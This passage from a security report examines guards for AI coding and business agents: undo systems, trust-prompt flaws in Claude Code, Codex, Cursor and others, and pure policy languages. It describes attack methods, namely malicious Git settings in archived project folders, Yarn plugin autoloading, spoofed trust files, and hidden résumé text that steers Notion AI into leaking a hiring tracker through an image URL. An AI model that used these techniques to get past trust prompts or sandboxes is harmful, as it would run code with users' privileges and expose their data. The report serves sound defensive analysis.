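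A simulator of this kind avoids the side effects of a trial run, but the guard's verdict then depends on how accurate the prediction is. If the simulator has no information about the cinema's trigger, it will predict 300 deleted bookings and no emails, and the manager might approve the deletion on that basis. A guard could improve the simulator by querying the real database more often, but then it would be acting on the real system again.

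### Holding effects back, and undoing them

Another approach lets the agent work but holds back the results until the end. In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a system that handles local changes and outside actions differently. When the agent edits or deletes a file, the change goes into a shadow copy of the workspace that only the agent sees. When it sends a message, the message waits in an outbox. The system also records which earlier results the agent used to produce each later one. Before anything becomes final, the system examines the task as a whole, then either releases the changes and messages or discards them.

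This lets the guard detect problems that don't show up in any single call. In one example, an agent investigating a fault reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log, and drafts a chat message from the summary. Each step looks reasonable, and the message may not contain the key in recognisable form, but the record shows that the message depends on a file containing a secret.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky tasks. Without protection, the harmful effect went through in all 45. Cordon stopped it every time, while stand-ins for existing kinds of defence stopped it in 14 tasks, detected it too late in five and missed it in 26. Undoing a failed task took a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the agent could resume correctly in all 15 checks. The team built the tasks and the stand-ins, and chose risks that a transaction would expose, so Cordon's lead would probably be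 smaller on tasks designed by others.

Cordon can hold back only what passes through it. If the cinema's database called the email service itself, the message would never enter the outbox. Cordon blocks tools that it can't control or records that they have crossed the boundary. Commands run without network access by default, but a command that declares a need for it can reach approved hosts while it runs, and those requests apparently leave before the final check. Holding a message back also isn't always possible, because an agent that needs a reply can't continue until the message has been sent.

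Once an outside action has happened, software can at best compensate for it, for example by refunding a payment. *SagaLLM* prepares compensating actions in advance, and *STRATUS* keeps a stack of the actions it has taken so that a separate agent can reverse them. According to Waghmare and Sufi, *POLAR* works out a sequence of actions that might undo a call before the call is made, and rejects the call if it seems too hard to reverse. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) sets the goal that rollback or compensation should leave no invalid side effects after a failed task. That is achievable for a file, but the cinema can't undo its email to 300 customers and can only send them a second one.

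Undoing a change can also do damage. Waghmare and Sufi had software restore files after an agent's edit, sometimes after a colleague had also edited them. Restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work. Merging the versions preserved edits in separate paragraphs, but the software had to set overlapping edits aside. In the SQLite database, removing a table the agent had created could also remove a row someone else had since added to it, yet the database would look as it had before the agent started. A guard that undoes its trial within milliseconds is less likely to cause such damage than one that waits for a person to decide.

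All of these methods depend on knowing which actions have effects. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a system that logs an agent's tool calls and, after a failure, looks for an action to compensate for each one. If it can't find one, it treats the tool as having had no side effects. But a compensating action may be missing because nobody has written one, or because the call, like sending an email, can't be undone. Kubernetes refuses a dry run when a webhook's effects are unknown, which is inconvenient but safer.

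## Code and requests that run before the user has answered

The cinema's guard deleted bookings to give the manager a number to base a decision on. Other software acts before the user answers with less justification, because its developers put the question after steps that should have depended on the answer.

Suppose a developer takes over a language school's website, and the previous contractor sends the whole project folder as a compressed archive. When the developer unpacks it and starts a coding agent there, the first screen asks whether they trust the folder's contents. This trust prompt exists because a project folder can contain settings that make a coding tool start other programs with the developer's own permissions. A developer who has never met the contractor may well answer "no", but that protects the machine only if the tool hasn't yet acted on anything in the folder.

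Before the user has answered, coding agents often run other programs inside the project folder to tell the model which version of the project is there and which files have changed. These programs may also read the folder's settings and run any program named there, even though the queries look harmless.

Most start-up queries collect facts for the model and play no part in the decision about trust, so they aren't guards. The guard here is the trust prompt, and the problem is that it appears too late.

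### Git queries at start-up

A project folder can contain a Git setting that names a helper program, which Git runs during routine status commands to speed them up. An attacker who prepares a folder can name their own program instead, and any tool that asks Git for the folder's status will start it. *A Git Config Key Ran Code in Seven Coding Agents*, by the security company grith, cites a 2022 advisory in which the researcher Justin Steven reported that the Git project had no plans to change how Git handles dangerous settings like this one.

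The blogger paddo (2026) describes in *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* how makers of code editors dealt with the problem. In 2021, version 1.63.1 of Microsoft's VS Code stopped running Git until the user had trusted the folder, and JetBrains then fixed its editors. Steven's advisory listed other software that ran Git when opening a folder.

The coding agent Claude Code also started programs before its trust prompt. In *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI*, Yaniv Nizry, a researcher at the security company Sonar, describes logging these programs and finding a Git status query among them. Version 2.0.34, released on 5 November 2025, no longer made that query before the user had answered, but Nizry found that version 2.0.50 still ran five other Git commands too early. Some attempts to exploit these commands failed, but one succeeded through a different setting. Anthropic had fixed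 this too by 16 December, in version 2.0.71.

One of those five commands read the user's email address from Git. Unsafe use of that address had caused an earlier start-up flaw, which the vulnerability database Vulners lists as CVE-2025-59041. Anthropic had fixed the unsafe use, but the command still ran before the prompt.

The status query came back in 2026. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026), Manifold Security found the old behaviour in version 2.1.193 of Claude Code, which Anthropic released on 25 June. Anthropic had fixed it by version 2.1.196, and grith says the patch came three days after the report. It isn't clear why the query returned. paddo read the release notes for the fixed versions and found no mention of Git or the trust prompt.

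On 1 September, Manifold reported eight flaws of this kind in seven command-line coding agents, under the name GitSpawn. Four of the flaws were still unpatched that day. At the same time, OpenAI published three vulnerability records for its agent Codex, crediting three unrelated research groups. One of the records came from the hacking contest Pwn2Own (Zero Day Initiative, *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting*, 2026).

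According to OpenAI's description of the status-query flaw, reproduced in OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19592* (2026), Codex automatically collected information about a repository. The helper program then ran outside the agent's sandbox, without an approval prompt and with the user's full privileges. The flaw's severity score is 7.3 out of 10.

In Claude Code and Hermes Agent, the attacker's program ran before the user had accepted the trust prompt, The Hacker News reports. In Qwen Code it ran before the user had logged in, and in Grok Build it ran on the first keystroke. In all four agents, the model took no part and made no tool call, so neither a more careful model nor stricter approval rules for tool calls would have helped.

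An ordinary clone, the usual way of copying a project from a service such as GitHub, doesn't carry the source project's local Git settings. For the attack to work, the folder has to arrive as files with its Git data intact, for example in an archive, in a synchronised folder or on a USB stick. The language school's new developer is exposed because the contractor sent an archive. A fresh clone from the school's GitHub account wouldn't have contained the setting. This requirement makes a mass attack harder, but people do hand over projects as archives, especially when a contractor leaves.

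Some of the fixes came after Manifold's announcement:

| Agent | Status on 1 September 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| goose | Fixed in 1.44.0 | |
| Codex CLI | Fixed in 0.131.0 | |
| Cursor | Fixed | |
| Claude Code, at start-up | Fixed by 2.1.196 | Still closed in paddo's test of 2.1.259 |
| Claude Code, cloud review command | Open in 2.1.252 | Unclear |
| Hermes Agent | Open in 0.21.0 | Developers merged a fix on 2 September |
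| Qwen Code | Open in 0.22.3 | No fix in grith's list a week later |
| Grok Build | Open in 1.0.13 | No fix in grith's list a week later |

The Hermes developers' fix didn't reach most users immediately. According to HOL's security notice *CVE-2026-71963*, the newest numbered release predated the fix, so users had to update to the newer code themselves. HOL found no public evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, which VulnCheck's *Hermes Agent 0.18.2* scores at 8.6.

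It is harder to tell whether the second Claude Code flaw has been fixed. It runs through a paid review command and uses a different Git setting, which Manifold hasn't named. grith examined versions 2.1.263 to 2.1.266 and found overrides for the first setting and a few others. This is good evidence that the first flaw is fixed, but nobody outside Manifold and Anthropic can tell whether the overrides include the setting that the second flaw uses.

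Some editors had the same problem long after VS Code fixed it. OSV's *CVE-2026-44465* (2026) records that, before version 0.227.1, Zed ran programs named in the same Git setting when a user opened a folder.

### Other early steps

Like Git, Yarn reads a project's settings before it responds to a query. Yarn installs the packages that a JavaScript project depends on, and projects can supply plugins for it. Claude Code checked Yarn's version number before showing the trust prompt. From version 2.0, Yarn loads the project's plugins even for that check, so the check ran code from the folder, according to CVE Program's *Claude Code Vulnerable to Arbitrary Code Execution via Plugin Autoloading* (2025). Anthropic fixed this in Claude Code 1.0.39. The vulnerability has a severity score of 7.7, and the record lists no exploitation.

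A second record, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025), describes what seems to be the same problem and lists the same fixed version, though it mentions only Yarn 3.0 and above. Teams normally store Yarn's plugins with the project's other files, so the plugins, unlike the Git setting, would probably arrive with an ordinary clone.

This would be easy to miss in a code review, because a version number has nothing to do with the project, and a reviewer who doesn't know Yarn well has no reason to expect a version check to load the project's plugins.

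A safety check in Codex fits this report's definition of a guard more closely. It classifies shell commands by how safe they are before Codex runs them. The security company Aikido found that on macOS and Linux, Codex sent some commands to a parser meant for Windows, and that this parser could run a program supplied by the project. The program would run during the check, before the command reached the sandbox where Codex would normally run it. Aikido rates the flaw as only medium risk, but it is one of the clearest examples of an agent's own safety check doing what it was supposed to prevent. OpenAI fixed the flaw in version 0.136.0.

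Cursor's command-line agent can work in a separate copy of a project so that it doesn't disturb the developer's files. To prepare the copy, it ran a setup command that the project supplied. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* reports that the command ran before the trust prompt, and outside the sandbox even if the user had explicitly turned the sandbox on. The file containing the command arrived with an ordinary clone.

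Manifold reported the flaw on 20 July 2026. Three days later, Cursor released a version that ran the setup command only after the trust prompt. Cursor then closed the report as "informative", a label for reports with no security impact. It gave two reasons: the attack required the user to clone or open a malicious repository, and the report hadn't shown a way around the trust prompt. Manifold replied that cloning repositories is what the product is for. The second reason is hard to reconcile with the fix, which made the command wait for that prompt. Manifold also said that the setup command still ran outside the sandbox after the fix.

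A project can also interfere with the trust decision itself. OSV's *GHSA-mmgp-wc2j-qcv7* (2026) describes a flaw that could put a Claude Code user in a permissive mode without showing the trust prompt, because the project's own settings took effect too early. NVD's *CVE-2026-40068* (2026) describes another flaw, in versions 2.1.63 to 2.1.83. Claude Code decided whether it already trusted a folder partly by reading a file in that folder, and it didn't validate the file's contents. An attacker who knew or guessed the location of a folder the user had already trusted could get a malicious project treated as trusted too. Claude Code would then skip the prompt and immediately run the project's hooks. A tool should base the decision to show the prompt only on information that the project can't supply.

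### Changes that load when the user sees them

Asking the user to approve a single edit can also come too late. Notion is a service for shared documents, and its AI assistant can edit them. PromptArmor's *Notion AI* describes an attack in which a user uploads a job applicant's résumé and asks for help updating a hiring tracker. Hidden text in the résumé leads the assistant to insert an image into the tracker. The image's address points to the attacker's server and ends with the tracker's text.

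Notion AI saved the edit before it warned the user and asked whether they trusted the outside site. The user's browser therefore tried to load the image, and whether the user then accepted or refused, the request had sent the salary expectations, the interviewers' comments on candidates and other internal details to the attacker's server.

Notion also used a model to scan uploaded documents for hostile text. PromptArmor argues that such text could manipulate the scanning model too, but didn't focus on defeating it because an attacker could put the text somewhere the scanner didn't appear to cover, such as a web page.

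PromptArmor reported the flaw on 24 December 2025 through HackerOne, which receives such reports for software makers. Five days later, the report was closed as "not applicable". PromptArmor published its findings on 7 January 2026. Notion told PromptArmor the same day that HackerOne's staff had assessed the report before it reached Notion's own team, and deployed a fix for the document edits that night. The quick repair suggests that the difficulty was getting someone to recognise the fault. Anyone watching a screen recording of the attack would see a warning appear as designed, and could tell that the data had already gone only from the attacker's server log.

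Even if Notion had waited for approval before saving the edit, the browser would have made the same request if a preview had included the image. PromptArmor therefore recommends that Notion stop loading images from outside sites in the assistant's edits unless the user has explicitly agreed. It also recommends a browser policy that blocks requests to unapproved sites. A person can judge a proposed image from its address shown as plain text, though a long address full of encoded data isn't easy to read.

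PromptArmor also found that Notion's email assistant loaded outside images in drafts. This risk was smaller because the assistant seemed to have access only to documents the user had mentioned. The fix Notion confirmed was for document edits.

Cursor's downloads of remote JSON schemas had much the same effect. In both products, part of the software acted on a document's new contents before anyone approved a web request.

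### What accepting the prompt covers

Nobody in these disputes defends running a project's code before the user answers the trust prompt. Anthropic treated this as a flaw in October 2025, when it fixed the trust-prompt bug recorded in GitLab's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025). The disagreement is about what may run immediately after the user answers "yes".

The language school's project might define a local tool server, a program that gives the agent extra tools through the Model Context Protocol. *TrustFall*, a May 2026 report from the security company Adversa AI, examined four command-line agents: Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI. In all four, a project could make such a server start as soon as the user accepted the trust prompt, before the user had asked the agent to do anything and before the model had called a tool. The server ran outside any sandbox with the user's full permissions.

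The four prompts gave the user different amounts of information, though all of them offered "yes" as the default:

| Agent | Does the prompt mention tool servers? | Does it list them? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No |
| Copilot CLI | No | No |

Anthropic declined Adversa's report as outside its threat model, the set of attacks the product is supposed to resist. Anthropic considers the trust prompt the security boundary for everything in a project's configuration, and holds that a user who accepts the prompt has consented to all of it. Adversa doesn't dispute Anthropic's right to draw the boundary there, but objects that the consent isn't informed. The prompt reads, "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" Adversa thinks a reasonable user would take this as a question about the code in the folder, not as permission for unseen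 programs to start and read files anywhere on the machine.

The prompt does state that Claude Code will be able to "read, edit, and execute files here". But "here" suggests the project folder, and "will be able to" suggests later, as the agent works. Neither phrase describes a server that starts immediately and can read the user's files in other folders.

In September 2025 Anthropic published an advisory, GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025), about an older version of the prompt, which asked only whether the user trusted the files in the folder. Anthropic conceded that users might not have realised that Claude Code could then execute those files without asking again, and it changed the text. Adversa says that a later version warned about tool servers and let the user continue without them, but that Anthropic removed both the warning and the option in version 2.1.

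Adversa also argues that Anthropic is inconsistent. If a project's settings try to turn off permission prompts, Claude Code shows a second warning in red, with "No, exit" as the default. Settings that start tool servers don't trigger this warning, even though a server can do harm without the model deciding anything. Anthropic answers that the two settings affect different parts of the product, and that the red warning is an additional layer of defence for one of them. That explains how the difference came about, but a user who has seen the red warning could reasonably assume that anything equally dangerous would also trigger it.

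Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) also looks at code that runs after the user trusts a folder but before they make their first request. Codex requires a separate review for a project's hooks. It skips each hook until the user has approved its exact definition, and asks again if the definition changes. The review doesn't cover the contents of any script that a hook runs, and Datadog found that a project could get the same result without a hook by defining a local tool server. Datadog also found that in Claude Code, a trusted project's settings could make the agent's own Git queries start a program from the project folder instead of Git.

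Datadog thinks developers tend to look for malicious hooks and skills because these have had the most attention, and may not expect code to run in other ways before they have typed anything. It advises them to treat trusting a project like running its setup script, and to open unfamiliar projects on a disposable machine without sensitive credentials. In practice, Datadog is accepting Anthropic's definition of trust and asking users to learn it.

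For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115. The practitioners mostly understood their agents through what they could see and review, such as outputs and changed files, and were much less sure what the agents did out of view. Salerno and colleagues also cite earlier work on phone permissions and browser warnings, which found that people often pay little attention to these prompts, and less as they see more of them. The study covers permission requests in general and doesn't test the wording of any trust prompt, but a program that starts silently when the user accepts one is the kind of activity the practitioners said they couldn't see.

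A user's consent to a folder also remains in force after the folder's contents change. Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* describes a hypothetical maintainer of an open-source project who trusts their own repository and, months later, uses the agent to review changes proposed by strangers. The maintainer's answer was right when they gave it, but it now covers files that somebody else wrote. This check-to-use gap can last for months. Codex narrows it for hooks by asking the user again when a hook changes.

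Anthropic documents that Claude Code doesn't verify trust when it runs non-interactively, as it does in automated pipelines that review proposed code changes, so no user answers at all. Adversa showed that a proposed change could define a tool server that started on the pipeline's machine and read the credentials there. The person who set up the pipeline couldn't have seen a change that a stranger would propose later, even if setting it up counts as consent on everyone's behalf. Adversa recommends running the agent automatically only on code that someone has already reviewed, and keeping production credentials off the machine.

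### Waiting for the answer, or removing dangerous settings

Developers have fixed the Git flaws in two ways. Some make the tool wait for the user's answer before it runs Git, as VS Code does. Others let the tool run Git early but override the dangerous settings each time.

Waiting for the user's answer doesn't require the developer to know which settings are dangerous. It would also have prevented the Yarn flaw if it had applied to every outside program. Waiting has little downside, since the model doesn't need the branch name or the list of changed files until the user makes a request. The tool may take slightly longer to get ready after the user answers.

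The rule to wait for the user's answer has to cover all code and requests. Version 2.0.34 of Claude Code postponed the status query but still ran five other Git commands before the answer. Waiting also depends on a sound trust decision, and in the two flaws that OSV and NVD record, a project could influence that decision. Waiting gives no protection in automated runs, where nobody is asked, or after a user has trusted a folder without noticing an odd Git setting.

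Overriding settings does work in those situations. paddo tested version 2.1.259 non-interactively, in a new folder whose Git settings named a harmless marker program. The program didn't run, although it did when paddo checked the folder's status with Git directly. grith tried a similar experiment with Git alone. Overriding the setting stopped the program, but a protective option that Git introduced in 2022 did not. That option deals with repositories hidden inside other projects.

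Developers have to find every dangerous setting, which is difficult. OpenAI's three records for Codex each concern a different setting. The fix for Hermes Agent blocks ten routes, and according to HOL, its tests show that two separate switches are necessary when the agent compares files, because using only one leaves the other route open. Datadog Security Labs makes a similar point about environment variables, the named values that programs inherit when they start. Any program can treat one as an instruction, so a list of dangerous names will always be incomplete.

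The developer also has to apply the overrides every time the tool calls Git. Anthropic added the cloud review command to Claude Code after fixing the flaws that Nizry found. When Manifold tested it, the command's Git calls didn't override the setting that Manifold used. paddo concludes that developers can forget the overrides whenever they add a feature that calls Git.

The helper setting exists to speed up Git, so an agent that ignores it may run status queries more slowly for a developer who has set up a helper for a very large project.

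The two repairs work well together because each covers cases that the other misses. A tool could start all outside programs through one shared function. This function would block every program until the user has trusted the folder, and would remove the known dangerous settings after that. A new feature would then get both protections if its author used the function.

Either repair can be lost later, as the return of the status query in June 2026 showed. Nizry's method of finding the original flaw would also work as a routine test. Before each release, a developer can open an untrusted folder, leave the prompt unanswered, and log every program the tool starts. The developer doesn't need to know about Git's settings or Yarn's plugins, because any logged program that reads the folder needs an explanation.

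## What it means for guard code to be pure

Each fix in the previous section stops particular programs or settings from taking effect too early. A more general fix is to write the guard so that it can't act at all.

Suppose a furniture shop's AI agent proposes to refund $180 for a lamp that arrived broken. The shop allows refunds of up to $200, asks a manager about larger ones, and refuses any refund more than 90 days after the order. If the guard receives the amount, the order date, today's date and these rules, it can reach a verdict by comparing numbers, without contacting another machine or opening a file.

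This is a pure guard, meaning that its verdict depends only on its stated inputs and that running it has no side effect. It works like a function in mathematics:

*verdict = decide(action, facts, policy)*

The action is the proposed tool call. The facts are a snapshot, a fixed copy of the information needed for the decision. The verdict is "allow", "deny" or "ask". If it is "ask", the guard only returns that word, and other software asks the manager.

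A pure guard has to meet four conditions:

- The same inputs always give the same verdict. A guard that refers one refund in fifty to a manager at random fails this condition. A judging AI model usually fails it too, because it may answer the same question differently the second time.
- It always ends. A guard fails this if a crafted input can keep it busy forever.
- It reads nothing except its inputs. A guard that consults the clock itself fails this, and nobody can later reproduce its verdict from the recorded inputs.
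- It changes nothing outside itself, and sends nothing except its verdict.

Meeting one condition doesn't guarantee the others. For example, a guard might look up every host name in a tool call and ignore the answers. Its verdicts would be repeatable, but each lookup could still reveal the call to a domain's owner. A developer who tested the guard only by comparing verdicts wouldn't detect this leak.

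### Storing results between calls

Many programs save time by storing a result in case they need it again. This changes the program's memory, so a very strict reading of the fourth condition would forbid it. Computer scientists have a weaker notion, observational purity, that allows it. *Checking Observational Purity of Procedures* (2019) defines a procedure as observationally pure if each argument always gives the same result, whatever calls came before and whatever other code runs in between. The paper's example is a procedure that calculates factorials and stores the last one. Callers can't tell from the results whether it calculated a number or reused a stored one.

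That definition covers only inputs and results, so the guard with the pointless lookups would pass. The definition must also require that nobody outside the guard can observe what it stores or does. Krishnan and Monrose, for example, guessed people's searches from a cache that a DNS resolver keeps only for speed.

A guard that stores verdicts also has to index them by all three inputs. If it indexes them by the refund alone, it may keep approving $180 refunds after the furniture shop lowers its limit to $100.

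### Questions that don't change the answer

The idea behind pure guards is much older than AI agents. *Command Query Separation* (2005), an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, credits that term to Bertrand Meyer's book *Object Oriented Software Construction*. In lecture slides, Meyer expressed the principle as "Asking a question shouldn't change the answer". It divides an object's operations into queries, which return a result without changing the system's observable state, and commands, which change the state without returning a result.

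The word "observable" allows for stored results. *Specifying Reusable Components* (2010), which also separates queries from commands, requires only "abstract purity", which means that a query may rearrange an object's internal data as long as the information the object represents stays the same.

Meyer also developed design by contract, in which programmers write assertions, statements of what must be true at certain points in a program. As Practicalli's *Command–query separation* explains, these are annotations and not part of the program's logic, so running them shouldn't affect its state. This matters in practice because programmers often switch assertions off in finished software to save time, and if an assertion did necessary work, the software would stop working properly without it.

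The same reasoning gives a test for a guard. Everything apart from the verdict should be the same whether the guard runs once, five times or not at all. An agent that revises and resubmits a call can easily make its guard run five times.

Meyer's principle isn't quite enough for a guard, though, because it covers only changes of state. A query may send a customer's name to an outside company without changing the answer or any record. Kubernetes' sideEffects field has the same limitation.

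### Languages that leave out the dangerous parts

A developer can write a pure guard in an ordinary programming language, but nothing stops a colleague from adding a web request to it next year. Some systems avoid this by making people write rules in a language that has no way to express such a request:

| Rule language | Where it decides | What a rule can read |
|---|---|---|
| Seccomp filters | Linux, for requests from programs to the operating system | The request's number, its direct arguments and a little metadata |
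| CEL | Kubernetes, for proposed changes to a cluster | Variables declared in advance, and in some places the user's permissions |
| Starlark | OpenAI's Codex, for shell commands | The command, as a list of arguments |
| Cedar | Amazon's AgentCore Policy, for tool calls | The request, data about users and resources, and context such as the time |

The seccomp filter is the most restricted. To open a file, a program makes a system call, a numbered request to the operating system. The request contains a pointer, the location in memory where the file's name is stored, rather than the name itself. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, a filter can't follow pointers, so it can read the location but not the name.

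A system call filter can't read the file name in a call, which prevents a common attack on tools that check system calls. If the filter could read the name, another part of the program could replace it after the check and before the operating system used it. But the restriction also means that a filter can't allow files in one folder and refuse those in another. The kernel's developers say that system call filtering "isn't a sandbox".

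Linux has a more flexible variant that hands the system call to a separate program, which can find out more about the call and act on the caller's behalf. Linux man-pages' *seccomp_unotify(2)* warns that this mechanism isn't meant for enforcing security policy. For programs that read a caller's memory, the kernel developers advise copying all the arguments first and deciding from the copy. The copy is a snapshot, like the facts in the refund example. The program then has to act on the same copy, much as LangChain's repaired image download connects to the address it checked.

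CEL, the Common Expression Language, lets Kubernetes administrators write rules that run inside the API server, without a separate webhook. The proposal to adopt it, Kubernetes' *KEP-2876*, argued that webhooks made custom object types much harder to develop and operate. SUSE's *Introduction to CEL* says that CEL expressions have no side effects and always terminate.

Kubernetes also limits how much work each expression can do, and measures that work in cost units instead of seconds. The same expression with the same input always uses the same number of units, however busy the machine is. A time limit would also stop runaway rules, but the same rule might then succeed when the machine is idle and fail when it is busy, which would break the first condition.

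Kubernetes' CEL functions for web and network addresses show what a pure rule can and can't check. A rule can extract the host name from a link and check whether a numeric address refers to the machine itself. None of the documented functions looks up a host name, so a rule can't detect that an ordinary-looking name leads to a private server. In some places, a rule can also check whether a user has permission for a particular action. The result depends on permissions that aren't part of the proposed change, so the rule is pure only if those permissions count as one of its inputs.

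Codex uses rules to decide which commands may run outside its sandbox. OpenAI's *Rules* lists three possible decisions, "allow", "prompt" and "forbidden". If several rules match a command, Codex applies the strictest decision. The rules are written in Starlark, which resembles Python, but OpenAI says the rules engine can run them without side effects such as touching the file system. A rule's author can include examples of commands it should and shouldn't match. Codex checks these when it loads the rule, which is safe because checking an example doesn't run the command. OpenAI still calls the feature experimental, though its *Running Codex safely* describes using such rules on its own engineers' work.

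This purity limits what Codex can check when a command is complicated. It can split a simple chain of commands and check each part. But a command to delete every file whose name ends in ".log" affects different files depending on the folder, and a guard would have to read the folder to list them. Codex applies the rules to such a script as a single command, without trying to interpret it, so a rule that allows one harmless part doesn't let the rest through.

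A pure rule language doesn't make the surrounding product pure, as the parser flaw that Aikido found in Codex shows.

Cedar, a policy language from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, comes closest to the definition at the start of this section. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Cedar* that its decision engine always terminates and always gives the same decision for the same request, policies and data about users and resources. The language has no general loops, and its policies have no side effects. If a rule depends on the time, the application has to supply it with the request. The team proved important properties of the design in Lean, a program that checks proofs, and ran extensive random tests to confirm that the working code matched the design.

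AWS applies Cedar to agents through AgentCore Policy, and announced its full release on 3 March in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A gateway between the agent and its tools checks each request against the policies and refuses any request that no policy permits.

Because Cedar leaves so much out, software can analyse a set of policies without trying them on real requests. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives an example in which one policy allows gold customers refunds of less than $100, while another forbids gold and platinum customers refunds of less than $500. Prohibitions override permissions in Cedar, so no gold customer could get a refund under the first policy. The analysis finds the conflict by turning the policies into logical formulas. In Cutler and colleagues' tests, producing and solving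 such formulas took an average of 75.1 milliseconds.

Such an analysis can't show whether the shop meant to set its limit at $200 or typed an extra zero. Rashidi found that every enforcement mechanism in a survey of 39 papers assumed an honest policy author, and none dealt with errors in writing the policy. A pure guard with a wrong limit makes the same mistake every time, which at least makes it easier to find.

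Open Policy Agent, which *Knowledge Activation* suggested as a way to build validators for agents, instead lets a policy make a web request in the middle of a decision. Open Policy Agent's *HTTP* documents the function for this, http.send. A policy that uses it can fail all four conditions. The verdict may depend on a remote server's reply, which can differ from one decision to the next. The request has a five-second limit by default, but the policy's author can remove it. The policy reads data that isn't among its inputs, and the request can use any web method, including POST.

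Open Policy Agent tells policy writers that they must not use its function for sending requests to change external systems. It explains that the engine stores replies, so a repeated decision may not send a new request. This is a good reason, but the warning doesn't cover disclosure. Even a read-only request may reveal to the remote server which refund the shop is considering.

Authors want this function because a policy that fetches its own facts is simpler to set up than one that relies on other software to supply them. The stored replies also help with consistency, because two identical requests within one decision normally get the same reply.

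### Splitting the refund check in two

The furniture shop can get both the facts and a pure decision by splitting the check into a first step that gathers facts and a second that decides. For a more realistic check, suppose the shop also refuses to refund more than the customer paid, asks the manager if the customer has disputed the charge with the card company, and wants a photo of the damage.

| Fact | Where the gathering step gets it | What can go wrong while gathering |
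|---|---|---|
| Refund amount | The agent's tool call | The model may have chosen the wrong amount |
| Order date, price and earlier refunds | The shop's database | Little, if the query only reads |
| Open dispute | The payment company's server | The company learns that the shop is asking about this order |
| Photo of the damage | A link in the customer's email | The shop's server contacts an address that the customer chose |
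| Today's date | The server's clock | Nothing, if the clock is right |

Suppose the customer ordered the lamp and a shade 30 days ago for $240, has had no earlier refund and hasn't disputed the charge, and the photo has arrived. The decision step compares $180 with the $200 limit, 30 days with 90, and $180 with the $240 paid, and returns "allow". If the shop had already refunded $100, total refunds would come to $280, more than the customer paid, and the step would return "deny". A developer can test both cases by typing in the numbers, without a database or a customer. If someone questions a refund a year later, the shop can run the decision again on the recorded facts.

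The check as a whole can still have side effects after the split. If the gathering step opens the photo link, it makes the same request an undivided guard would, and the link may point to an address inside the shop's own network. Calling the second step "pure" could give a false sense of security to a manager who doesn't ask about the first step.

The split puts every risky operation in one short piece of code, where a reviewer can question each one. The shop might decide to accept photos only as attachments, which removes the worst item in the table. It can also gather facts starting with the least risky. If the database shows that the order is 200 days old, the verdict is "deny" whatever the payment company would say, so the gathering step can stop without contacting it.

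Another option is to fetch facts on a schedule instead of when an action needs them. Styra's *HTTP Datasource Configuration* describes a commercial version of Open Policy Agent that downloads data from a web service every 30 seconds by default, and policies use the stored copy. For the refund check, the shop could regularly download its whole list of open disputes. The payment company would know that the shop had the list, but not which refund it was considering. OpenAI's index of public addresses has the same advantage. However, the shop's list can be up to 30 seconds out of date.

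A pure decision also depends on who supplied the facts. AWS gives a sample policy that forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order. The policy gets the current time from the system but takes the order date from the tool's input, which the model writes. If hostile text led the model to give a more recent date, the policy would use that date and might allow the refund. The sample is meant to show that policies give the same result in any order, but a developer could easily copy it. Elsewhere in the same post, AWS notes that a customer's tier comes from a login token that the model can't alter. The furniture shop should likewise look up the order date in its own database.

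AgentCore also allows a gathering step. Its gateway can run "interceptors" as well as Cedar policies. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes interceptors as custom code that runs before or after each tool call. Cedar's guarantees don't cover that code, so a customer who wants to know whether the gateway's checks have side effects has to examine the interceptors as well as the policies.

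### Verdicts on old facts

The main objection to a pure guard is that the facts it receives may be out of date by the time the agent acts. Suppose the guard finds no earlier refund for the lamp, but a colleague refunds the customer over the phone while the agent is preparing the payment. The shop then pays twice, even though the guard's verdict was correct for the facts it received.

Impure guards have this check-to-use gap too. A guard that queries the database while deciding still has an old answer by the time the tool runs, and DNS rebinding succeeds even against guards that do a fresh lookup. Developers who write pure guards are tempted to use older snapshots, such as a list downloaded 30 seconds ago, but purity makes the age of the facts easy to record because they arrive as a separate input.

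Researchers have only recently begun to study the gap between check and action in agents. Rashidi's survey puts just two of its 39 papers in this category. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, call theirs the first study of the problem. They studied the agent's own steps, not a separate guard. For example, an agent may find a free hour in a calendar, but someone else could take it before the agent books it.

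They started with 97 tasks from AgentDojo, an existing set of agent tests, and removed those designed as attacks and those with only one tool call. That left 66 tasks. By hand, they judged that 56 of these contained a step that relied on an earlier reading staying true. They then tried three defences on an agent using OpenAI's GPT-4o:

- Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky sequences reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
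- A monitor watched for pairs of tools that GPT-4o had labelled as risky from their descriptions. It caught 25% of the vulnerable cases in the reference solutions, but only 14% in the agent's own plans.
- Joining two tools into one reduced the average gap between them from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 seconds in a simulated workplace chat.

With all three defences, the share of completed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, and the gap shrank by 95%. If each task counts once, the number of vulnerable runs fell from about eight to about five, which is too few to say much about how well the defences would work elsewhere. Lilienthal and Hong don't explain why the starting figure is 12% when they judged 55 of the 66 plans vulnerable. They also didn't test whether an attacker could use the vulnerabilities they counted.

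The shorter gap is probably the more useful result. It should make accidental clashes much rarer, since a colleague is unlikely to refund the same lamp within that tenth of a second. It helps less against an attacker who can choose when the change happens, as the owner of a domain can.

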